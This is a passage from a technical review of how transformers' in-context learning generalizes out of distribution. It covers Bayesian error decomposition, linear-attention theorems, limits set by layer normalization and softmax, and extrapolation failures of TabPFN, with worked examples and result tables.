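Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) found that their transformer failed both on the sum of a line and a sinusoid and on very fast sinusoids. The two failures look similar on a plot, but Bayesian theory gives them different explanations. Even a perfect predictor for the training mixture could fail on the sum. That predictor would succeed on a very fast sinusoid, so the transformer must have failed there because it was a worse predictor.

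### Bayesian prediction and the two mixture failures

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's average error on a mixture into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the examples, and no predictor can remove it. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones. Suppose the training functions are y = x and y = 2x, equally often, and the prompt contains only the final input x = 1. The Bayes-optimal prediction is 1.5, and the posterior variance is 0.25. A model that predicts 1.7 has a squared error of 0.49 or 0.09, which averages 0.29. This average is the sum of the posterior variance and a Bayes gap of 0.04.

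Wakayama and Suzuki prove that uncertainty about the function's class falls exponentially with the number of examples. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which having to identify the class added little error. They also show that, for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the Bayes gap shrinks with more and longer training prompts, down to a limit set by the network's size.

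These results concern average error over the training mixture. A line plus a cosine has zero probability under that mixture, so a model could predict anything for it without changing its average error. The Bayesian formula doesn't determine a prediction either, because after three noise-free examples it normally divides zero by zero. The first example fixes the slope of a line, and the second rules that line out. The first two examples leave a list of possible cosines, and the third normally rules out all of them, so both classes have zero density.

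If the predictor assumes a little noise, the formula gives a definite answer, but that answer may be a high-frequency cosine that happens to pass close to the examples. In the training distribution, a frequency of 6 has about a billionth of the density of a frequency of 1. With an assumed noise variance of 0.01, the faster cosine still becomes more probable than the slower one if its total squared error is lower by about 0.42. With a variance of 0.0001, a difference of 0.0042 is enough. A Bayesian predictor that assumes almost no noise could therefore fit a rapidly oscillating curve to examples from the sum of a line and a cosine, so the transformer's erratic curves on such functions are not evidence that it learned the training mixture badly.

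Rare frequencies are different, because every positive frequency has positive density in training. Three noise-free examples from a cosine almost always leave the true cosine as the only candidate, so its low prior density makes no difference. An exact Bayesian predictor would recover a cosine of frequency 6 from three examples, so the transformer's failure there is part of the Bayes gap.

This argument assumes there is no noise, as in the main results of Yadlowsky and colleagues. With noise, the predictor needs enough examples to outweigh the prior. A frequency of 5 has about 1/8,500,000 of the prior density of a frequency of 1. If the true cosine has height 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, each example multiplies the odds against a slow wave by about e on average, so roughly 16 examples would offset the difference in prior density.

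More training also might not have closed the gap, because a network of this size may be unable to compute the exact predictor, which has to distinguish many candidate frequencies precisely. The failure could come from this limit, too little data on fast waves, or incomplete optimization.

Rare functions also contribute almost nothing to the training loss. The Bayes gap over all sinusoids would have to be below 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to guarantee an average squared difference of at most 0.01 from the Bayesian predictions at frequencies above 5. For frequencies above 2, a gap of 0.0002 would be enough. A model with a very low training error could therefore do well on uncommon frequencies and fail completely on extremely rare ones, as the transformers did.

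### What one layer of linear attention learns

To prove which distribution shifts a trained model tolerates, researchers have studied models simple enough to solve exactly. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett used a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that turns attention scores into positive weights. They trained it on linear functions with standard normal coefficients and normally distributed inputs, whose covariance matrix Λ describes how widely they vary in each direction.

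They proved that training reaches the lowest possible error for this layer, given a suitable starting point, unlimited data and infinitely small steps of gradient descent. For a prompt with M examples, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where x is the final input and Γ is a fixed matrix, close to Λ if the training prompts were long. Least squares has almost the same formula, but replaces Γ with the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples in the prompt. The layer therefore corrects for the spread of its training inputs, even if the test inputs have a different spread.

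The layer generalizes to new weight vectors of any length or direction. With many examples, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches Λw, and multiplying by Γ⁻¹ recovers w. If the outputs aren't a linear function of the inputs, the layer approximates the best linear predictor. The final input can also come from a different distribution, as long as there are many examples and their inputs follow the training distribution.

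Rescaling the inputs breaks the method, just as it breaks gradient descent with a fixed step size. If every input is c times as large, the layer's prediction is c² times the correct value, no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

The length of the training prompts also limits accuracy. For standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions and training prompts of 40 examples, Γ is 1.525 times the identity matrix. Even with unlimited examples in the test prompt, the layer estimates each weight at only 66% of its true value, so its squared error is about 12% of what it would be if the layer always predicted zero.

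More varied training inputs don't solve the scaling problem for this layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew a new variance for each coordinate in each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1, but the layer still has to use one fixed multiplier for each coordinate. With long prompts, the best multiplier is 1/3, so the prediction is correct only when the variance is 3. On average, the layer predicts a third of the true value. The training data covered every test case and the prompt contained enough information to estimate the variances, but the layer fails because it cannot divide by them.

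A full GPT-2-type transformer did better in their experiments. After training on inputs with a fixed variance of 1, it handled moderate changes in variance but failed at scaling factors of 4 and 9. Training on random variances helped, although the model still didn't match least squares at a factor of 9.

### Training on separate subspaces

The fixed matrix also determines which weight vectors a layer can recover when those used in training don't cover every direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training distributions for linear attention. In the first, the weight vectors come from a normal distribution on a single r-dimensional subspace, apart from a tiny amount of variation in other directions. In the second, each vector comes from one of two perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces, chosen at random.

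Both layers were tested on subspaces at an angle θ from the first subspace towards the second. With very long prompts, the layer trained on one subspace has an error of r·sin²θ plus the unavoidable noise, while the error of the layer trained on both falls to the noise level at every angle. The table shows noise-free errors for r = 5, where always answering zero gives an error of 5.

| Angle from the first subspace | Trained on one subspace | Trained on both |
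|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.25 | 0 |
| 45° | 2.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 3.75 | 0 |
| 90° | 5 | 0 |

For example, in two dimensions, suppose the training weights always lie along the first axis and the test weights are (0.71, 0.71). With a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to the test weights, but the trained matrix keeps only the first coordinate, so the layer predicts with (0.71, 0), an error of 0.5. If other training functions have weights along the second axis, the matrix keeps both coordinates and the layer recovers (0.71, 0.71), even though no training function combined the two axes.

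The guarantee can require long prompts. For r = 5 without noise, the theorem ensures an error below 0.5 when training and test prompts each contain more than 99 examples, and below 0.05 when they each contain more than 1,089.

Kwon and colleagues summarize the negative result as a failure after training on a single Gaussian (normal) distribution, but the failure depends on that distribution occupying too few dimensions. In another experiment, they trained the layer on a single Gaussian that covered all 5 dimensions of the space, and it handled a test distribution with a different shape.

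Training the linear layer on a union of subspaces produces the same matrix as training it on a single normal distribution with the same covariance, because its squared error depends on the training weights only through the average of wwᵀ. An exact Bayesian predictor would instead infer which subspace the weights came from and fit only r coefficients. Given test weights between the subspaces and a little noise, it would select one subspace and predict incorrectly. The linear layer generalizes to these weights partly because it can't select a subspace.

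Real transformers can select, so the theorem may not apply to them. Kwon and colleagues tested a 6-layer GPT-2-type model in 20 dimensions, with two 5-dimensional training subspaces and prompts of up to 150 examples. Its error was also close to zero at every angle when the prompt was long enough. When the model was trained on one subspace, its error matched the formula.

The result was less favourable in the 2023 experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, where a 12-layer transformer trained only on sparse linear functions, with 2 nonzero weights out of 20, did poorly on dense ones. These sparse functions lie in 190 different planes, which together span the whole space. Without noise, a linear attention layer trained on them would learn the same matrix as one trained on dense functions. The transformer may instead have learned to exploit the sparsity. It also trained on 80 times as many sequences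 as the model of Kwon and colleagues, which gave it more time to specialize.

The evidence on nonlinear functions conflicts too. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model on multiples of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx), with only one of the three in each prompt. They report negligible error on combinations of all three, and they saw the same pattern with Hermite polynomials. But the transformer that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on five separate waves did badly on sums of them. Its prompts had at most 40 examples, and the training sets differed, but no experiment isolates which difference matters.

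Neither result covers a line plus a sinusoid of unknown frequency. With three fixed cosines, a model only has to find three coefficients, as in linear regression. But if the frequency can take any value, no fixed finite set of functions can represent every possible sinusoid. Kwon and colleagues also distinguish their setting from mixtures of separate function classes.

### Whether span explains the cap experiments

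Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning appears to generalize out of distribution when the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. This condition fits Hill and colleagues' results, but it does not fit the threshold in Goddard and colleagues' cap experiments, because even the narrowest cap spanned the whole space.

With very long training prompts, the linear layer would learn the correct matrix from a cap of any size, so there would be no threshold. Shorter prompts make it favour the directions common in the cap, but this produces a different pattern of errors, in which the error on a weight vector is exactly the same as the error on the opposite vector. This is because the layer's prediction is proportional to the outputs, so reversing the sign of every output reverses the prediction.

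Suppose the layer learns to predict from 50 examples, with weight vectors drawn from a 15° cap in 10 dimensions. The best fixed matrix recovers 96% of a vector along the cap's central axis, in either direction, but only 23% of a vector perpendicular to it. With very long test prompts, the errors are about 0.002 along the axis and 0.59 perpendicular to it. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did well inside small caps and badly on the opposite side of the sphere. This layer cannot reproduce that difference because its error is the same for a vector and its opposite.

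The comparison isn't perfect, because the theorems assume training weights centred on zero, and a cap's vectors are not. A linear attention layer with more free parameters could add a fixed estimate based on the centre of the cap. Its errors would then differ between the two poles, but the explanation would depend on that estimate as well as on span. For linear functions with a single output, training on vectors that span the space seems necessary for full generalization, but it isn't sufficient for a transformer that can specialize within that space.

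### When each output is a vector

When a function has several outputs, even the span of the training tasks can be a misleading guide to which tasks a model will generalize to. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies functions y = A⁻¹x, where x and y have the same number of coordinates and the matrix A changes from prompt to prompt. The paper's linear attention layer has two trainable matrices, P and Q. Given many examples with standard normal inputs, the layer predicts P A⁻¹ Q x, so it is correct on a task if P A⁻¹ Q = A⁻¹.

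Cole and colleagues call the training tasks diverse relative to the test tasks if every choice of P and Q that is optimal on the training tasks is also optimal on the test tasks. They prove that, in that case, the test error goes to zero as the number of training tasks and the length of the prompts grow. The part of the error bound that comes from the change in tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples in the test prompt.

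A two-dimensional example shows how training on diverse functions can fail to produce generalization. Suppose each training function multiplies the two coordinates of x by separate numbers a and b. A layer with both P and Q set to the identity matrix gives the right answer for every a and b. So does a layer in which Q halves the first coordinate before the function acts and P doubles it afterwards. The test function swaps the coordinates, so (1, 1) should map to (1, 1). The identity layer is correct, but the other layer predicts (2, 0.5), because P no longer doubles the coordinate that Q halved.

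Both layers have zero training error, no matter how many values of a and b the training data includes. This proves that a failing solution exists, but not that training would find it.

Cole and colleagues give a condition that rules out such solutions for any test task. The training tasks are diverse enough if multiples of the identity are the only matrices that commute with every product A₁A₂⁻¹ of one training matrix and the inverse of another. (Two matrices commute if the order of multiplication doesn't matter.) In the example, every product is diagonal and therefore commutes with every other diagonal matrix, so the condition fails. Adding the swap to the training tasks satisfies the condition.

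After this addition, the layer can also learn a quarter turn, which maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). This turn is outside the span of the training matrices, meaning no weighted sum of them equals it. The layer can still handle it because the training tasks rule out every harmful choice of P and Q. Each training matrix also uses every input direction, unlike the weight vectors from a single subspace.

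Meeting the diversity condition, which concerns new functions, doesn't make the layer robust to changes in the inputs. When the input covariance changes, Cole and colleagues' error bound includes a term proportional to the size of the change, and more data doesn't reduce this term. Wakayama and Suzuki similarly find that the Bayes gap includes a penalty proportional to the distance between the training and test input distributions.

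### New input features and softmax attention

Input shifts can also cause a layer with ordinary softmax attention to fail. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a layer's exact error when every input is one of K perpendicular unit vectors, called features. Every feature appears equally often in the prompt, and the outputs come from a linear function with standard normal weights. To predict the output for a feature, the layer only has to find earlier examples with the same feature and copy their output.

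The layer does this by averaging the outputs in the prompt with its attention weights. If the final input is feature k, let s be the attention score of that feature and tⱼ the score of each other feature j. Then the error for feature k is

[(Σⱼ e^(tⱼ))² + Σⱼ e^(2tⱼ)] ⁄ [2K · (eˢ + Σⱼ e^(tⱼ))²]

The factor 2K appears because Deng and colleagues halve the squared error and count it only when feature k is the final input, which happens one time in K. Training raises s and lowers the other scores until the error is small.

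The test replaces the training features with another set of K perpendicular vectors of length 1. If K = 10 and all the new features are perpendicular to the old ones, the trained weights contain no information about the new directions. All the scores are then zero, and each feature receives a tenth of the attention. The formula gives (9² + 9)/(2 · 10 · 10²) = 0.045 per feature.

We can check this by calculating the expected error. The 10 outputs are independent with variance 1, and the prediction is their average. The correct output has a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, which contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the expected squared error, and the other nine contribute 9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Dividing the total of 0.9 by 20 gives 0.045. Always guessing zero gives 1/20 = 0.05, so the layer is only slightly better. Deng and colleagues compare the layer's performance to random guessing, but copying a randomly chosen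 output would give a larger error, 0.09.

The layer can also fail when the old and new features span the same space. With two training features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), training gives the matching feature a score of a/2 and the other a score of −a/2, for some large a. Rotating the features by 45° gives the new features (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

The first new feature is an equal combination of the old ones, so their positive and negative scores cancel. When this feature is the final input, both examples receive a score of zero and the layer averages their outputs, so the query fails. When the second new feature is the final input, the space is the same, but the matching feature scores *a* and the other scores 0, so the layer works as well as it did in training.

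Changing the sign of one old feature makes the layer perform even worse. If the features are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), both receive the same score whichever one is the final input, so the layer fails on both. Least squares would handle all of these changes, because the prompt still contains a noise-free example of every feature.

Deng and colleagues prove that the error stays close to its training level when the shift is small and within the original space. In their analysis, fine-tuning on the new features can reduce the error on those features to any chosen level, but the error on the old features may rise or fall. In a simulation with one of two features unchanged, the error on the old features rose when fine-tuning nearly reversed the other feature.

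Their tests on BERT, an older pretrained language model, support the wider idea that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. In a paraphrase-detection task, they rotated a third of the dimensions of the model's internal vectors, and the pattern of errors depended on which dimensions they chose. But these tests used BERT as an ordinary classifier, so they provide little evidence about in-context learning.

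### Assumptions that separate these layers from real transformers

The biggest simplification is using a single layer. A deeper transformer can estimate the input covariance in early layers and correct for it in later ones. The exact c² error is therefore specific to the single-layer model, although Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model also performed poorly on rescaled inputs.

The theorems also assume ideal conditions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett assume unlimited training data, while Kwon and colleagues analyse the best possible weights directly. A real training run ends before reaching the lowest possible error, and its data may never include a rare function. Cole and colleagues allow for a finite number of training tasks, but they guarantee generalization to new tasks only as this number and the prompt lengths grow without limit.

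The inputs are equally simple. The linear-attention theorems mostly assume normally distributed inputs, Wakayama and Suzuki assume bounded inputs and functions, and Deng and colleagues assume a fixed set of perpendicular features. In all these settings, the examples in a prompt are interchangeable, unlike the words in a text, whose order affects the meaning.

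## Architectural limits on numerical extrapolation

The one-layer models in these theorems leave out parts of real transformers, such as layer normalization, which rescales each internal vector to a standard size. Some researchers argue that these parts limit how far a transformer can extrapolate, whatever its training data. If so, broader training data would only move the point at which predictions fail.

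### Predictions that stop growing

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small transformers on one-dimensional linear functions, f(x) = ax + b. They distinguish two senses of learning such a function. A model has learned it in the first sense, ICL₁, if its error is near zero on functions and inputs from the training distribution. It has learned it in the second sense, ICL₂, if it works out a and b from the examples in the prompt, so that its predictions are accurate for any line and any input.

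Many of the transformers met the first standard, but none met the second. In the main experiment, a, b and x all came from a standard normal distribution during training. At test time, the researchers multiplied the standard deviation of a and b by up to 10 and did not change the distribution of x. The table compares the squared error of a 12-layer transformer with that of two crude methods. One always answers zero, and the other averages the outputs of the three examples whose inputs are closest to the final input.

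| Spread of a and b | Transformer | Always zero | Three nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 | 4.01 |

When outputs are scaled up by a factor of about 4 or more, averaging the outputs of three neighbours works better than the transformer. The average grows in proportion to the outputs.

The transformers' predictions also stayed within fixed limits, which Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call boundary values. In one run, they drew a, b and x uniformly from −5 to 5, so no training output could exceed 5 · 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples from f(x) = 9x, the 12-layer transformer followed the line up to about 30 and then kept predicting about 30. When the correct values were far enough outside the limits, the predictions became erratic but still did not exceed them.

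They conjecture that the network memorizes the largest and smallest outputs in its training data. Their results with normally distributed data don't fit this well. The limits were about ±13.7 for a 12-layer transformer and ±12 for a 6-layer one trained on the same distribution. A run of 1.3 billion examples should also contain a few hundred outputs above 13.7. The limits therefore seem to depend on the network as well as the data.

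Training on a wider range moves the limits outwards but makes predictions less precise. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) measured this trade-off with four training ranges, each used for both the inputs and the coefficients a and b. The test inputs always lay between −1 and 1.

| Training range | Error, test coefficients within ±1 | Within ±5 | Within ±10 |
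|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

The error of 2,218 in the last row is only 0.02% of the average squared output in that model's training data, which is about 11 million. For the model trained on ±1, the corresponding figure is 0.002%. Training minimizes the absolute squared error, so when outputs are in the thousands, being accurate to a hundredth barely lowers the loss. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from the loss function. Naim, Bolte and Asher also do not count the ±100 result as evidence of an architectural limit.

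### The ceiling set by layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. GPT-2-style transformers do this before every attention and feed-forward step, and once more before a readout turns the final vector into a prediction.

Naim, Bolte and Asher first show that the normalization inside the layers sets no ceiling on predictions. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after L layers is

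X_L = X₀ + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_L

where X₀ represents the original input and each Φ is one layer's addition. If the input is very large, X₀ can carry that size all the way to the last layer.

The final normalization removes it. For a vector with d coordinates, the squared deviations from the mean add up to d times the variance. Dividing by the variance leaves d, so the normalized vector z has length √d, however long the original was. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator makes it slightly shorter.) If the readout multiplies z by a weight vector w, then

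|w · z| ≤ ‖w‖ · √d

With 256 coordinates, as in these experiments, no prediction can exceed 16 times the length of w. The layer's learned scale and shift, and any constant in the readout, can change this limit but can't remove it. Every non-constant polynomial exceeds any fixed limit for large enough inputs, so a transformer of this kind cannot achieve ICL₂ over all inputs.

For example, suppose the final vector is x·(1, 0, −1) + (0, 1, 0), or (x, 1, −x). At x = 10, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 8.18, so the first normalized coordinate is (10 − 0.33)/8.18 = 1.18. The last column gives the predictions of a readout that multiplies this coordinate by 1.41, the factor that makes the prediction correct for y = x at x = 1.

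| x | First normalized coordinate | Second | Prediction for y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 0.008 | 1.73 |
| Limit | 1.225 | 0 | 1.73 |

If the second coordinate held information from the examples in the prompt, that information would influence the prediction less and less as x grew.

The same thing happens in a full transformer of this type. The vector for the final input starts as a multiple of x plus a fixed term for its position. Each layer works on normalized vectors, so the amount it adds is bounded. When x is large enough in magnitude, the final vector points in almost the same direction whatever the examples are, with the direction depending on the sign of x. The prediction therefore settles at one fixed value for large positive inputs and another for large negative ones.

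These values need not be near the largest outputs in training. In one transformer that Naim, Bolte and Asher trained on lines with outputs between −2 and 2, predictions settled at −0.39 for large positive inputs and 0.15 for large negative ones. This is further evidence against the conjecture about memorized extremes.

### Failures below the ceiling

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the bound, which could be far above any value the model has to predict if the readout weights are large enough. The bound explains a failure only if the correct answer exceeds it. The sum of a line and a sinusoid takes values of ordinary size, so the bound can't explain the erratic predictions in the 2023 experiment.

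The ceiling imposed by the final normalization does not fully explain failures on large outputs either. Naim, Bolte and Asher removed the ceiling by training a second transformer from scratch without that normalization. They trained both models on lines with coefficients within ±1.

| Test coefficients within | Error with final normalization | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 |
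| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 5.11 |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 35.98 |

The second model did slightly worse on the largest coefficients. It would have predicted well if the network had computed the right answer internally and the final normalization had merely cut it off. When the researchers multiplied all the outputs in a prompt by the same factor, the model's predictions also grew by less than that factor, whereas least-squares predictions grow by exactly that factor.

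Transformers can also fail on inputs no larger in magnitude than those they were trained on. A transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 was much less accurate on inputs between −1 and 0. Hill and colleagues' tests on perpendicular subspaces likewise changed the direction of the inputs but not their typical length.

The error rises more steadily than the word "cliff", which Naim, Bolte and Asher use to describe it, suggests. As a share of the average squared output, the squared error is 2% at a coefficient range of ±2, 15% at ±3, 37% at ±5 and 65% at ±10. It grows more than 4,000-fold between ±1 and ±2, but it starts very close to zero.

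They found similar errors for polynomials of every degree from 1 to 6, and took this as a sign of a shared architectural cause. But all six models were also trained on the same range, which could explain the similarity.

The problem also occurs with functions of several variables. Another transformer, trained on small random ReLU networks with ten inputs, had an error of 23% of the average squared output on data from its training distribution, 79% when the outputs were ten times as large, and 77% when the inputs were only three times as large.

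### Attention to too few examples

The other component that Naim, Bolte and Asher hold responsible is attention. If the highest attention score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, softmax gives that position a weight of at least

1 ⁄ [1 + (n − 1) · e^(−Δ)]

where n is the number of positions. With 80 positions, a gap of 2 guarantees the top position only 9% of the attention, but a gap of 10 guarantees it 99.6%. The prediction then depends on very little of the prompt.

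They measured this with the effective context size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals n when attention is uniform over n positions and 1 when a single position receives all of it. When they kept the examples in the training range but drew the final input from a range nine times as wide, the average effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8.

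In a simplified attention layer without normalization, the examples in the prompt can lose their influence when the final input is large. Suppose the score between the final input x and any number t in the prompt is x · t, and the final input can also attend to itself. At x = 10, the final input's own score is 100, while an example value of 2 scores 20, so its weight is e^(−80) times that of the final input. The layer's output is then almost the same whether the examples come from y = 2x or y = −2x. Naim, Bolte and Asher prove more generally that, as x grows, the part of such a layer's output proportional to x depends on the weights and the prompt's length, but not on the examples' values.

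It is less clear whether concentrated attention causes the failures. Flattening the attention weights of a trained model did not restore its accuracy. The researchers also trained transformers from scratch with a flatter softmax and with four other kinds of attention. With coefficients within ±10, these models had errors of 28 to 38, compared with 27 for the standard transformer. However, these tests used larger coefficients and ordinary inputs, whereas the measurements of concentration used a different shift, to larger final inputs.

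Linear attention, one of the alternatives, had an error of about 30, although the single linear-attention layer that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed handles weight vectors of any length. That layer's predictions are proportional to the outputs in the prompt, but a 12-layer transformer also contains normalization and feed-forward layers, which can break this proportionality.

A network with neither attention nor normalization, built much like Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's simpler architecture, did even worse. Its error was 0.00007 on lines like those in training, 0.26 with coefficients within ±2, and 42 within ±10. A network trained on a narrow range can therefore fail outside it without either component, although final normalization caps the output and attention may well stop tracking the examples.

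### Multiplication and numerical precision

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Jerry Liu and colleagues find that softmax attention is also poor at multiplying numbers. They judged transformers by the standards of numerical software, which should solve a problem to nearly the full precision of the computer's arithmetic, whatever the size of the numbers.

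In one study, transformers had to solve systems of 20 equations in 5 unknowns. Adding layers improved precision at first, but 64 layers were little better than 32, and the lowest squared error was about 10⁻⁸. Ordinary gradient descent reached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, an error almost a million times smaller.

When Liu and colleagues made the target values ten times as large, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of about 10⁸. The larger scale alone accounts for a factor of 100.

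To find the cause, they broke gradient descent down into copying, linear transformations and multiplication, and trained transformers on each separately. Transformers with two layers reached an error of about 10⁻⁸ on copying and on linear transformations, but even those with eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

They also prove that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. No such layer could do so over an unlimited range, because its output is a weighted average of linear functions of the inputs. If all the inputs become ten times as large, this average can grow roughly tenfold at most, while the squares grow a hundredfold. A feed-forward layer of ReLU units can approximate a square over a limited range, but its output also grows at most linearly with its input.

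Liu and colleagues therefore turned to BaseConv, an architecture with multiplication built in. Each layer computes two linear functions of its input, mixes one of them across positions with fixed weights, and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. A BaseConv network with weights set by hand carried out gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³.

Such a network did no better than a transformer when trained to solve the whole problem. The researchers instead trained a three-layer BaseConv network to compute a single gradient step, and applied it repeatedly. They also had to change the training procedure, because random differences between batches of training data obscured the small corrections that high precision requires. Repeating the step gave an error about 100,000 times lower than the best transformer's. On unfamiliar targets, the increase in error was 10,000 times smaller.

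The comparison is uneven because the BaseConv network was trained on correct gradient steps and the researchers supplied the loop, whereas the transformer had to learn a whole method. Linear attention can also multiply exactly, and after the same kind of training it reached a similar precision on familiar problems. But on unfamiliar targets it did almost as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. So an architecture that can multiply doesn't necessarily learn a general method.

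Layer normalization also reduced precision by a factor of more than 1,000 in networks trained to compute a few gradient steps at once, but Liu and colleagues could not train deeper networks stably without it.

### Changes to the architecture

Building the fitting method into the network gave the best results on larger coefficients. Naim, Bolte and Asher combined a transformer with ridge regression. The transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. Ridge regression then fits the outputs to these features and a constant, so multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies every prediction by ten.

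On lines with coefficients within ±1, the hybrid's error was 0.0007, higher than the ordinary transformer's 0.000009. Within ±10, the hybrid's error was 0.08, while the transformer's was 27. The hybrid's error grew by about the factor of 100 expected from the larger outputs alone, so its relative accuracy barely changed. But the hybrid's guarantee covers only the scale of the outputs. The inputs still pass through an ordinary transformer, and the designer has to know in advance that ridge regression suits the task.

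A simpler change is to divide the outputs in each prompt by their typical size, then multiply the prediction by the same number. This helped with very large coefficients but raised the error on familiar lines to 0.10.

*SSA* (2025), by the same three researchers and a fourth, replaces softmax with a trainable scoring function. It reports that with this change, small transformers generalize substantially better from in-context learning and a GPT-2-like model predicts web text better. The paper treats softmax as one contributor to the failures. The results with linear attention suggest that removing softmax is not enough, so any benefit would have to come from the particular replacement.

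Other recent changes address longer prompts, which pose almost the opposite problem for attention. If the right position's score is 5 higher than every other, that position receives 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Tripling the scores at the longer length would raise its share above 99%. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) tests a softmax that scales up the scores with length in this way, using a 12-layer language model that has to find a piece of information in contexts up to about ten times the training length.

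*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) combines length-dependent scaling with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some of its models kept improving on an in-context learning task at 256,000 tokens, 32 times the training length. Naim, Bolte and Asher found that attention was already too concentrated when inputs were unusually large, so sharpening it is unlikely to help there.

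The position of layer normalization also affects the longest sequence a transformer can count exactly. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) derives how this maximum length grows with the permitted size of the network's weights. If the weights can be eight times larger, the maximum length grows roughly eightfold for softmax attention without normalization, about fourfold with normalization after the attention step, and about sixteenfold if that normalization has a learned scale. Linear attention without normalization after it can count sequences of any length with one fixed set of weights. These results assume the best possible weights, and a trained network may fail on much shorter sequences.

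## Larger pretrained models given unfamiliar functions and rules

Most of the experiments so far used small transformers trained on a few function classes. Larger models train on far more varied data, but researchers usually know less about what it contains. TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables, lies between the two because people use it on real data, but a program generated its training tables.

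### A transformer trained on artificial tables

A TabPFN prompt is a table in which some rows are complete and serve as examples. The network fills in the empty target column of the other rows by in-context learning. Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced the first version in 2022 for tables of up to 1,000 rows, and later versions accept larger tables.

In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), the program makes each training table from a random structural causal model, a network in which each variable depends on its causes and on random noise. Each variable's value is a weighted sum of its causes' values, passed through a randomly chosen function. Running the causal model once with fresh noise produces one row. The program uses some of the variables as columns and another as the target.

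For example, the program might draw A at random, set B to 2A plus noise, and set C to B − A or zero, whichever is larger. If the table gives A and C as inputs and B as the target, the network has to infer how B depends on them from the complete rows alone. It trains on millions of tables, each from a different causal model.

This is Garg and colleagues' method with a much broader mixture, so the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all the causal models that could have produced the table. Helli and colleagues think that probably no real dataset comes from exactly such a causal model, but they find the approximation useful in practice.

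The approximation seems to work well on many real problems. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) finds that TabPFN sometimes beats specialized methods for prediction when the input distribution changes. It also sometimes beats Lasso on data that meet Lasso's assumptions.

### Answers larger than any in the examples

TabPFN does much worse when the correct answer lies outside the range of the outputs in the prompt. *From Tables to Time* (2025) adapts TabPFN-v2 to forecasting and reports that the model's predictions stay within or close to the range of past values even when the future values do not.

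The paper attributes this to the training program, which assigns each table's rows to the examples and the queries at random, so a query's output usually lies between outputs the network has already received. With 102 examples, a random query's output has only a 1 in 103 chance of being the largest, and even then it will often be only slightly larger than the next one.

Queries far beyond the examples are so uncommon in training that mistakes on them barely raise the average error, as was true of the rare frequencies in the 2023 experiment.

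In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of extrapolation on rules without noise. They started from 100 grade-school word problems and 14 competition problems, and had a language model turn each into a program with variable inputs. They then ran each program many times to fill a table. One example is the pricing rule p(1 − d)(1 + t), where p is the price, d the discount and t the tax rate. A $125 item with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108.

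In the main test, each method received 102 rows as examples and had to predict the outputs of 26 others. Cheng and colleagues chose the 26 rows either at random or by taking those with the largest outputs. When they took the largest, 96% of the correct answers were larger than any output in the examples, although most of the inputs stayed within their usual range. A prediction counted as correct if it rounded to the right whole number. The table gives the results for the grade-school problems.

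| Method | Correct, random rows | Correct, largest outputs | Median R², largest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Always the largest output in the examples | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |
| Least squares | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
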